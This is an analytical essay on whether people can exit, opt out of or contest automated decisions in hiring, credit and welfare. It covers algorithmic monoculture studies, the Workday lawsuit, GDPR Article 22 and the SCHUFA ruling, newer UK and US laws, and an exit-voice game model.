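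Some companies can profit from customers' wish to avoid an automated system. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers and answers their questions with a chatbot, but offers a named adviser to anyone who pays £15 a month. If 600 customers pay, the bank earns £9,000 a month from them. A lazy monopolist, by contrast, loses the money of the customers who leave. The bank would lose some of its extra income if the chatbot improved enough that some customers stopped paying for an adviser.

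Two books argue that this division already exists. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) that institutions tend to deal with privileged people in person and with everyone else by machine. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks, in *Automating Inequality* (2018), studied American systems for deciding welfare claims, housing homeless people and screening reports of child neglect. The child-welfare model, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, drew heavily on records of public services. A family that paid privately for therapy or drug treatment did not appear in those records, so it avoided the data collection as well as the public service. These case studies do not establish how often richer people escape automated decisions.

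Records from a hiring vendor suggest that people applying for well-paid jobs at large companies often do not avoid automated screening. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers. The jobs ranged from entry level to director and were mostly white-collar, including well-paid jobs in finance, although about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving goods. The advantage of applicants for well-paid jobs may be that they have other ways in, such as a friend who passes a CV directly to the hiring manager.

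### Poor people who leave anyway

Many poor people avoid institutions that keep records on them, so it is wrong to claim that only privileged people can leave. The sociologist Sarah Brayne tested for this avoidance in *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), using two large surveys of young Americans. People who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than others to deal with medical, financial and educational institutions and with formal employers. They were no less likely to take part in civic or religious groups, which they would probably also have avoided if they had simply withdrawn from society. This pattern suggests that they wanted to stay out of official records.

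Brayne's evidence is observational and does not isolate the effect of software. People with a criminal record may also avoid employers because employers turn them down. Still, her evidence shows a kind of exit that Hirschman's school example leaves out. The parent who pays private-school fees gets a better school. A man who avoids the hospital because he fears that the police will find him there harms his health and gains only safety from being found, and the hospital never learns why he stayed away.

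### When every employer uses the same model

Even a person who can look elsewhere gains nothing if she gets the same decision there. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. If all ten use the same model and the same information, they all reject the same 40%, so the number of different models matters much more than the number of employers.

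| Independent models among the ten employers | Chance that all ten reject an applicant | Out of 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 5 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 16,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 40,000 |

Systemic rejection occurs when every available deployer refuses a person because the deployers' systems produce the same judgement. Researchers usually cannot see why a person was refused, so they count everyone refused by all the deployers, including people who would have done badly anyway.

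Suppose again that ten employers decide independently, but half of the applicants are strong and half are weak. Each employer rejects 20% of the strong applicants and 60% of the weak ones, so the overall rejection rate is still 40%. All ten employers now reject about 1 applicant in 330, nearly thirty times as many as before, although no two employers share a model. A high number of people rejected by every employer therefore does not by itself show that shared software is the cause.

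*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells O'Neil's best-known example, the story of Kyle Behm. One employer after another rejected him, and he eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that a single employer's arbitrary rule does not usually wrong anyone. An employer who rejects applicants with long surnames is foolish, but those applicants can work for someone else. The rule becomes a serious moral problem when a whole sector adopts it and shuts the same people out. In later work that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel suggests that firms should add some randomness to their screening, so that a low score does not count against an applicant everywhere.

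### Measuring algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that it can do harm even without such a disaster. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one that is available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own. When both use the shared ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list. With its own algorithm, it would have ranked the candidates independently and might have avoided a mistake in the shared ranking. The result concerns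 the quality of the people hired and does not imply that more people go without jobs.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an early attempt to measure the effect on individuals, divided the observed rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently. For example, if two models each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, both will fail 1%. If both in fact fail 3%, the ratio is three. On standard test datasets, the researchers found that models trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Several of the researchers later worked on the pymetrics data.

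In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues then compared commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found some inputs that every available system got wrong. When one company's system improved, most of the gains went to people whom another company's system already handled correctly. But a misheard recording is very different from a lost job, and neither study observed real hiring.

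The pymetrics data filled that gap, covering 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to recognise people who played like the client's current employees in the same role, and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications did not receive a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because a typical position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at those the software had not recommended.

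Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If every application had carried an independent 41.8% risk of rejection, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, because people who apply ten times may be the ones the software keeps rejecting. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce.

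Part of the explanation is that at least 42 models were used for positions at more than one company, so an applicant could get the identical score twice. Pymetrics also kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for any new application, so someone who played badly on a bad day could not try again for most of a year.

Bommasani and colleagues checked whether this pattern was specific to one vendor by looking at an earlier experiment, in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what one would expect if the companies had decided independently. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline's team made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and those differences can lead to many people being rejected everywhere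 even when companies share no software. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the pymetrics applicants were.

They also ran a simulation to test whether applicants could have avoided rejection by applying elsewhere. They took about 940 applicants at random and ran each one's game results through 495 pymetrics models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. Everyone therefore had an exit in principle, but nobody applies for every job in the market. When the researchers limited each applicant to jobs connected with those she had sought, she needed 25 applications to bring her risk of rejection everywhere below 1 in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent of one another. Even then, a recommendation only put her application in front of a recruiter.

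The burden also fell unevenly by race. American regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.9, which passes this test. But when the researchers tested each position separately, about 11% of positions failed for Black applicants, and these drew 26% of all applications by Black people. Applicants who wanted to avoid those positions could not have identified them.

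Newer studies have looked at large language models, which many employers now use to read CVs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, each using a language model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been independent, and 75% if all the firms had used the same ranking. Variety among vendors therefore helps a good deal, but much less than it would if their rankings were independent. The simulation did not consider which applicants suited the job.

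Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of this agreement. For each of 76 occupations, they gave ten models from different companies a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which candidate to call for interview. They changed the name and graduation date on one CV to signal a different race, sex or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

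Post-training raised the share of candidates whom all the models turned down from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the new agreement was probably good judgement, because the post-trained models were better at matching skills and experience to the job. But they were also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction. The exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% for the best-placed demographic group to 21.7% for the worst-placed. Bone and colleagues used fairly small, freely available models, so their exact figures may not hold for the systems employers buy. Still, their result shows how a single stage of training can make models better at assessing candidates while also making them more uniformly biased.

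### The argument from a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger. If 90 firms have one job each and there are 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work whatever algorithms the firms use. An applicant who comes second at the first firm will come first at the next, because the winner is no longer available.

In one example, three candidates, A, B and C, apply to two firms with one job each. If the firms share an algorithm, they rank the candidates in the same order. There are six possible orders, and C comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and C gets no job in 12. C's chance of getting no job is one in three either way, because sharing an algorithm changes which candidate is left out but not how many are.

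This argument is a good reply to predictions that shared software will cause mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring about credit. Lenders do not have a fixed number of loans, and if they all apply the same cut-off to the same score, one applicant's loan does not improve another's chances. More variety among lenders would then mean more loans, although some would go to people who could not repay them. The argument does not apply to welfare or policing either, where an agency can flag as many people as it likes.

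Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep rejecting the same people year after year, since any decent one would take new qualifications and recent work into account. They call a system that scores people only on fixed traits a caricature. Pymetrics came fairly close to such a system during the 330 days in which it reused a person's game results.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that where firms use different algorithms, candidates who send more applications have a better chance of a good match, and richer people can usually send more. A shared algorithm removes that advantage. On this view, easy exit may favour the privileged, much as Hirschman feared with schools. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the advantage is sometimes reversed, because unemployed people may have more time to apply.

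### Mobley v. Workday

An American court may soon have to consider how much of this happens. Workday sells human-resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley says its screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). He sued in 2023, and the case now includes claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

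Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case against Workday in 2024. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the software marks people down for signs of disability such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies discriminating. According to Claims Journal, the company says its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

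By September 2026 the plaintiffs were seeking a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the request and to break up the group of 15,000. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Two of Workday's arguments bear on exit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company denies that its customers share a single judgement. It says that two companies built three separate features and trained them on different data, and that each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of these features and from nearly 500 that had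 not. If that is right, avoiding the software might not have helped the plaintiffs. But rejection and silence are common everywhere, and a list of bad experiences cannot show whether these outcomes were more common where the software was on.

Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. That may be a strong legal point, since the group includes only people whom the software scored or sorted. It also shows how little an applicant can find out. Each employer knows which features it has switched on, but an applicant who wanted to avoid employers that use them would have to rely on the employers to tell her.

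## Do legal rights to opt out make leaving possible?

Some laws now require employers and lenders to tell applicants when software will evaluate them, and a few let applicants ask for a person to decide instead. If that works, an applicant can avoid the software's score without giving up on the job or loan, which makes this a different kind of exit from Hirschman's.

An opt-out lets a person avoid an automated decision before it is made. Many laws instead offer a right to human review, which lets people ask a human to reconsider a decision the software has already made. Requesting a review is a way to contest a decision, so it is a form of voice rather than exit, though politicians and companies tend to describe both opt-outs and reviews as a right to a human decision.

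### Article 22

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Customers, job applicants and benefit claimants have this right, and couriers and drivers will get further protection from the EU's Platform Work Directive.

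Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may leave the decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the safeguards depend on that law. Stricter conditions apply whenever the software uses sensitive data, such as health records.

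The contract exception gives the applicant no exit, because the employer can score everyone first and provide human review afterwards. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly in their guidance, but they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift them. Consent comes closer to an opt-out because it must be freely given. A lender that turns away everyone who refuses has not obtained valid consent from the rest, so it has to offer another way to be assessed.

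In practice, people rarely treat consent as a decision. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a study of online advertising, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) noted that many people click "I agree" to any statement on the web.

The word "solely" narrows the rule further. If a recruiter weighs each application and can overrule the score, Article 22 does not apply. Regulators say that token human review is not enough to avoid the rule, but an applicant who receives a rejection email cannot tell whether the recruiter considered her application or just clicked "confirm".

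### The SCHUFA ruling

Lenders and credit agencies had another way around the rule, which the EU's Court of Justice largely closed in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

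SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. But the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, OQ could have demanded an explanation of the score only from the lender, which didn't have one.

The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

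The ruling therefore applies to the company that supplies the score as well as to the deployer, and the same reasoning could cover the vendor of the supermarket's hiring program. It offers less protection when the score is one factor among several. SCHUFA responded that most of its clients did not treat its scores as decisive, and a borrower would struggle to show otherwise. The ruling also does not let a borrower choose a different credit agency.

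### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected to two changes. One would have turned Article 22's prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The other would have let an organisation call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

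The second change would matter more to applicants. Today, a lender that receives 30 applications a day and employs three loan officers would struggle to argue that it needs software to decide them. Under the proposed wording, the officers' ability to decide the applications themselves would not count against the lender.

The Council, which represents the member states, resisted the first change, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed an early compromise text that dropped the weakening of Article 22. But part of the second change was back by April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) says the new compromise kept the prohibition and put the looser test of necessity in a recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble. The recital remained in the June text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).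 Recitals guide judges but do not bind them, so a court could still read "necessary" strictly, but lenders could cite the recital in their favour.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the two sides cannot start negotiating until it does (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). So Article 22 still had its original wording in December 2026.

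### Britain, California and Colorado

The table compares Article 22 with three newer laws.

| Law | Whom it covers | Can they avoid the software beforehand? | What can they ask for afterwards? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Anyone whose personal data the organisation processes | Only if no exception applies, or by refusing consent | Human intervention and a chance to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions | May 2018 |
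| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same | Usually not, unless the decision uses sensitive data | Human intervention and a chance to contest | February 2026 |
| California, privacy regulations | Residents dealing with larger businesses, including as job applicants | Yes, with exceptions | A human appeal, if the business offers one instead of the opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Consumers, employees and job applicants | No | Correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

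Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in 2025. The new rules mostly give up the idea that people can avoid automated decisions, but keep their right to challenge them. An organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software make a significant decision, provided the decision does not rely on sensitive data. It must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An automated decision is now defined as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for an organisation to claim that a decision is not automated because a token human reviewed it.

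California has the only real opt-out of the four. Its privacy agency's rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must notify people before using such software on them and let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse if it uses the software only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception covers much ordinary hiring. The employer initially decides whether it qualifies, and applicants can do little to check.

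Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone had complained. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the state replaced the act in May 2026, less than two months before it was due to take effect, after years of criticism that it was too broad and burdensome. The new law focuses on notices and individual rights.

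The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is wider than the other three laws in one respect, because it applies when software "materially influences" a decision, for example by ranking candidates, even if a person makes the final choice. It also covers public benefits and insurance. After a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played and how to request a review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the available evidence and must not default to the software's output.

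People can correct wrong facts about themselves but not scores or predictions. The deployer can refuse a human review if it would not be commercially reasonable, and only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights. An older Colorado privacy law does let residents opt out of some profiling, but not when they are applying for jobs.

The start date is also uncertain. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), it depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

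### One applicant opts out

Suppose the woman who scored 52 is applying in California in February 2027, and the supermarket chain is large enough for the rules to cover it.

1. Before the software scores her, the chain must show her a notice. It has to describe what the software is for, how she can opt out and how the chain will handle her application if she does.
2. The rules apply because nobody at the chain looks at applicants who score under 60. If a recruiter who understood the scores reviewed each application and could change the result, she would have no right to opt out.
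3. The chain checks whether it can refuse her. It could do so by offering a human appeal, or by relying on the exception for tests of ability. Assume that it does neither.
4. She opts out, and the chain must not score her. If it had already begun, it would have up to 15 business days to stop.
5. A recruiter reads her application. The chain must not retaliate against her for opting out, but the rules set no deadline for the recruiter's decision.

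The last step could defeat the purpose of the others. If everyone who scores 60 or more gets an invitation the next morning and the chain fills its vacancies within ten days, a recruiter who reaches the opt-outs on the eighth day will have few jobs left to offer, however carefully they read her application.

She also has to choose before she knows whether she would score 52, which would make opting out a good idea, or 75, which would make it a bad one. Suppose she thinks she has a 60% chance of an interview if the software screens her and a 50% chance if a busy recruiter does. She will opt out only if she has a particular reason to expect a low score, such as a long employment gap. A low number of opt-outs therefore wouldn't show that applicants trust the software.

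If she applied in Colorado instead, the chain would score her first and have 30 days to tell her how it had used the score. She could then ask for a human review, but by then somebody else might have the job. A borrower waiting for a review loses less, because the lender can still make the loan.

### How often people use these rights

Few people appear to use such rights, even after having them for some time. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, about two in five Europeans had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. The survey took place only a year after the GDPR came into force, and some respondents may have been thinking of something other than Article 22. Still, fewer people had heard of this right than of most other data rights.

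People can use a right to opt out only if they know about it. Since 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and tell candidates how to request an alternative selection process, though employers don't have to grant the request. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. This does not prove that the others broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tools do. An applicant who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer doesn't use a covered tool or has failed to comply.

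There is even less evidence on how people fare after opting out, and California's rules cannot provide any before 2027. Research on human oversight gives some reason for concern about reviews. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and concludes that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, partly because they defer to the software or override it badly. Opting out in advance avoids part of this problem, because the recruiter has no score to defer to.

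Human decisions can also be bad. In the experiment with 83,000 invented applications, employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than those with distinctively white ones. The researchers could not see whether a person or a program had screened each application, but discrimination in hiring is much older than the software. An applicant who opts out of automated screening may still face bias, and a person's bias may be less consistent than a program's and so harder to predict.

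### The case for cheap exit

The political philosopher Robert S. Taylor makes the general case for exit in *Exit Left* (2017), a book about power in families, workplaces and states. He belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with her at will, even if that person chooses not to. Republicans usually look to laws, hearings and votes for protection. Taylor thinks competition and mobility often protect people better, because an employer has little power over a worker who could start an equally good job tomorrow. The "left" in his title refers partly to the role he gives government, which he thinks should promote competition and pay for exit where people cannot afford it, for example with cash grants or help with moving and retraining.

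A borrower who can easily go to another lender does not have to find out how the first lender's model works, prove that it made a mistake or persuade anyone to care. The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR can make leaving easier, because it lets people take data they have provided to one company and give it to another. A borrower could use her payment history to show a new lender that she is reliable. The right does not cover scores that a company has inferred about her, or data that a public authority holds to carry out its official tasks.

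Opt-outs can also alert the supermarket chain to problems it would miss if rejected applicants simply went away. Suppose scoring an application costs the chain 10p and having a recruiter read one costs £4. If 100 of 10,000 applicants opt out, the chain pays an extra £390. If 3,000 do, it pays an extra £11,700, and a manager will probably ask why. But the chain may then make the opt-out link harder to find if that costs less than improving the program.

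Taylor's argument supports alternatives outside the organisation more strongly than it supports an opt-out within it. The applicant who asks for a recruiter still depends on the same employer, and the recruiter may be just as arbitrary. By Taylor's standard, she is free of the chain's power only if she has another good job to go to. That depends on the labour market and on whether other employers use the same model.

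### What opting out leaves in place

After she opts out, the chain still scores everyone else with the same program and threshold. In *Terms-we-Serve-with*, Rakova, Shelby and Ma (2023) take up Salomé Viljoen's objection to individual data rights and propose that affected communities help write the agreements under which companies use such systems. Their proposal also includes a right to refuse, which would work alongside complaints and repair.

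Critics also fear that opt-outs will remove the people most likely to press for change, as Hirschman feared would happen in schools. This is partly because someone who opts out has no score to challenge. Workday's argument that its AI never scored most of the plaintiffs shows how much a missing score can matter in court. OQ had a score and a loan refusal to complain about, and her case changed the legal position of every credit agency in the EU. She could not have done that by finding a lender that did not use SCHUFA.

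This objection is easy to overstate. A person who opts out can still campaign against the software, and it would be unfair to expect an applicant to accept a bad score so that others might benefit from her lawsuit. Reviews don't automatically help other people either. If recruiters overturn 30 of 100 refusals, the chain has good evidence that its threshold is wrong, but Colorado's right to reconsideration covers only the decision about the person who asked.

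Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes between empowering individuals, for example by asking for their consent, and protecting them with rules that apply regardless of what they agree to. This distinction is more useful here than the choice between exit and voice. A ban on certain automated decisions, or a duty to prevent discrimination, also helps applicants who ignore the notice and borrowers who have never heard of Article 22. Given how few people seem to use their rights, such rules should provide most of the protection. But they depend on a regulator to enforce them, and the people who write them cannot foresee everyone a program will misjudge.

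An opt-out is most valuable to people who know in advance that an automated system may misjudge them. An applicant whose stroke has affected her speech, for example, has good reason to avoid software that assesses recorded interviews, even if it works well for nearly everyone else. The opt-out helps her only if assessment by a person is as fast as the automated route and leads to the same jobs. The right to opt out must also bind the organisation that holds power over those who use it. California's opt-out applies to businesses, so a benefit claimant cannot use it against the state.

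## Does objecting work for people who cannot leave?

A benefit claimant who cannot opt out or turn to another agency can still object, but the agency may have no reason to listen. Hirschman thought that a complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, but he never worked out how much its weight depends on this. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) worked this out in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* by modelling his scheme as a game. Under their assumptions, an organisation never gives way to someone it knows cannot leave.

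### A game with one person and one organisation

The game begins after an organisation has taken something from a person. Clark and colleagues set the value of what it took at 1. They were thinking of governments and taxes, but an agency that cuts someone's benefit would fit equally well.

The person can leave, stay silent or object. Leaving gives her E, the value of her best alternative, and staying silent gives her 0. Objecting reduces her payoff by c because of the time, effort or risk involved. The organisation then either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she can leave or stay. Keeping her is worth L to the organisation, perhaps because it needs her work, her vote or her taxes.

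| What happens | She gets | The organisation gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She objects and it gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She objects, it ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She objects, it ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Solving the game starts with the last move. Once the organisation has ignored her, she has lost c whatever she does next, so she leaves only if E is above 0. If it is, she has a credible exit, meaning an alternative good enough that the organisation believes she would take it.

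The organisation can also work out whether she would leave if ignored. If she would stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving way, so it ignores her however much it values her. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way only if L is above 1. It therefore gives way only when E is above 0 and L is above 1. Even then, she will object only if winning is worth at least as much to her as leaving at once, that is, if E is no higher than 1 − c.

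The next table works through four cases in which objecting costs her 0.2.

| E | L | If she objected, the organisation would | Leaving gives her | Silence gives her | Objecting gives her | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | Give way | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | Object |
| −0.5 | 2 | Ignore her | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | Stay silent |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Ignore her | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | Leave |
| 0.9 | 2 | Give way | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | Leave |

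The first two rows differ only in her alternative. In the second row, the organisation still values her but knows she will stay, so it can keep both her and what it took. She has lost something worth 1 and would like it back, but silence is her best choice. An agency that receives few complaints therefore cannot conclude that claimants are content. Clark and colleagues call this silence "loyalty", by which they mean powerlessness rather than the attachment Hirschman had in mind.

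The third row resembles the job applicant's position. Suppose 400 people apply to the supermarket chain for ten jobs. If one of them withdraws, the chain hires somebody about as good, so L is close to zero. She may have an offer from another shop, which is good for her but gives the chain no reason to reconsider her score. For a benefit claimant, L may be negative, because the agency saves money if she leaves. L is assumed to be positive in the model, but a negative L would only strengthen the result.

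In the fourth row, the organisation would have given way if she had objected, but her alternative is so good that she does not bother. Clark and colleagues compare this to wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to reform but chose a private one instead.

They also consider what happens if the organisation can decide at the start whether to take anything. In the first row it leaves her alone, because if it took something she would object, and it would have to give way after her objection had already caused it some trouble. The people with the most influence may therefore rarely complain, since the organisation already treats them well. A bank might get few complaints from its richest customers because it treats them well, and few from its poorest because they expect complaining to achieve nothing.

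### How far to trust the model

The model depends heavily on the assumption that the organisation knows everything and wants to keep what it took. The organisation in the game acted on purpose and has nothing to learn from a complaint, unlike Hirschman's managers, who had let quality slip by accident. Schoppa objects in *Taking Voice Seriously* that even a ruler who cares only about revenue does not want to tax farmers so heavily that they eat their seed corn, and may not know that he has done so until they protest. Likewise, the supermarket chain would benefit from hearing that its program rejects good cashiers.

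Schoppa also argues that people who cannot leave have the most reason to act together. He expects leaders to respond more when leaving is either easy or impossible, and least in between. He supports this with reasoning rather than measurements, and his best example is a sharp rise in the price of water, which is visible to everyone and affects them all at once. Automated decisions usually reach people one at a time, so someone who receives a rejection or a demand for repayment may not know that thousands of others have received the same letter. Whether they can find each other and organise is a separate problem from whether one person's objection works.

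The assumption that the organisation knows who could leave also matters. Suppose L is 2 and the organisation cannot tell which objectors have alternatives. If it ignores an objector, it gets 1 if that person can leave and 3 if they cannot. Giving way always gets it 2, so it does better to give way to everyone if it thinks more than half of them could leave. Clark and colleagues conclude that people without alternatives should be careful not to reveal this. But a company that uses software to predict which customers will cancel can find out without being told, and save its concessions for those customers.

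### Making it costly to ignore people

If a person cannot threaten to leave, something else has to make it expensive to ignore her. A court could do this, but a right to sue may not be enough. With the figures in the second row of the table, if people who object can go to court at no further cost and the court orders repayment in one case in four, objecting is worth 0.25 − 0.2, or 0.05, which is slightly better than silence. But the organisation still does best by ignoring everybody, because it keeps the money in three cases out of four and in the fourth repays only what it would have repaid by giving way at once. It has a reason to give way at once only if the court adds a penalty of more than 3, or if losing one case means repaying people who never sued.

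Regulators can act without waiting for a complaint, so they can help people who do not know that software was used to assess them. But regulators need accurate information, and most of it has to come from the organisation they are investigating.

Clark and colleagues count voting against a government as a form of exit, so claimants who cannot leave the benefits agency may still have a credible threat against the ministers who run it. The threat is weak if there are few claimants or if they would never have voted for those ministers.

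Publicity works indirectly, by involving people whom the organisation does need. A supermarket chain can easily replace one rejected applicant, but not the thousands of shoppers who might read about her. The vendor of the hiring program is harder to embarrass, because it sells only to other businesses and most shoppers have never heard of it.

### Voice that persuades and voice that binds

Another possibility is a procedure whose outcome the organisation must follow. Frey and Schneider distinguish affective voice, which only tries to persuade those in power, from effective voice, which has a binding effect through a transparent process such as a vote. They do not think either is always better, since people need to argue before they vote, but they find that online platforms offer a great deal of affective voice and very little effective voice. A "like" or "mute" button, for example, changes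 what one user sees without committing the platform to anything.

In the game, effective voice removes the organisation's option of ignoring the objector, so E and L no longer matter. The outcome then depends on who sets the rules of the procedure. In 2009 Facebook let its users vote on a proposed change to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users took part. Only about 600,000 people voted, 1% of the 60 million required.

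Frey and Schneider suggest several possible reasons why users didn't vote, including laziness, ignorance of the vote, the dullness of terms of service and dislike of both options. The threshold may also have discouraged voting, because a user who expected turnout to fall far short had no reason to cast a vote that would be only advisory. Madrid's online platform for citizens' proposals set a much lower threshold, 1% of the city's population, but reaching it only obliges the city council to consider the proposal.

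When a tribunal can reverse an automated refusal, an appeal gives the person effective voice over that decision. But the same appeal usually gives her only affective voice over the program that produced it, because the ruling does not oblige the managers to change the program.

### Appeals against health insurers

Researchers use the term contestation for challenging a particular automated decision and asking for a review. There are few good figures on how often people do this, and the best come from American health insurance. Before many treatments, a doctor must ask the patient's insurer for approval, called prior authorization. A patient whose insurer refuses usually cannot change insurers in time, and the insurer may not mind losing someone who needs expensive care. Patients have a legal right to appeal, although in the model objecting would be hopeless.

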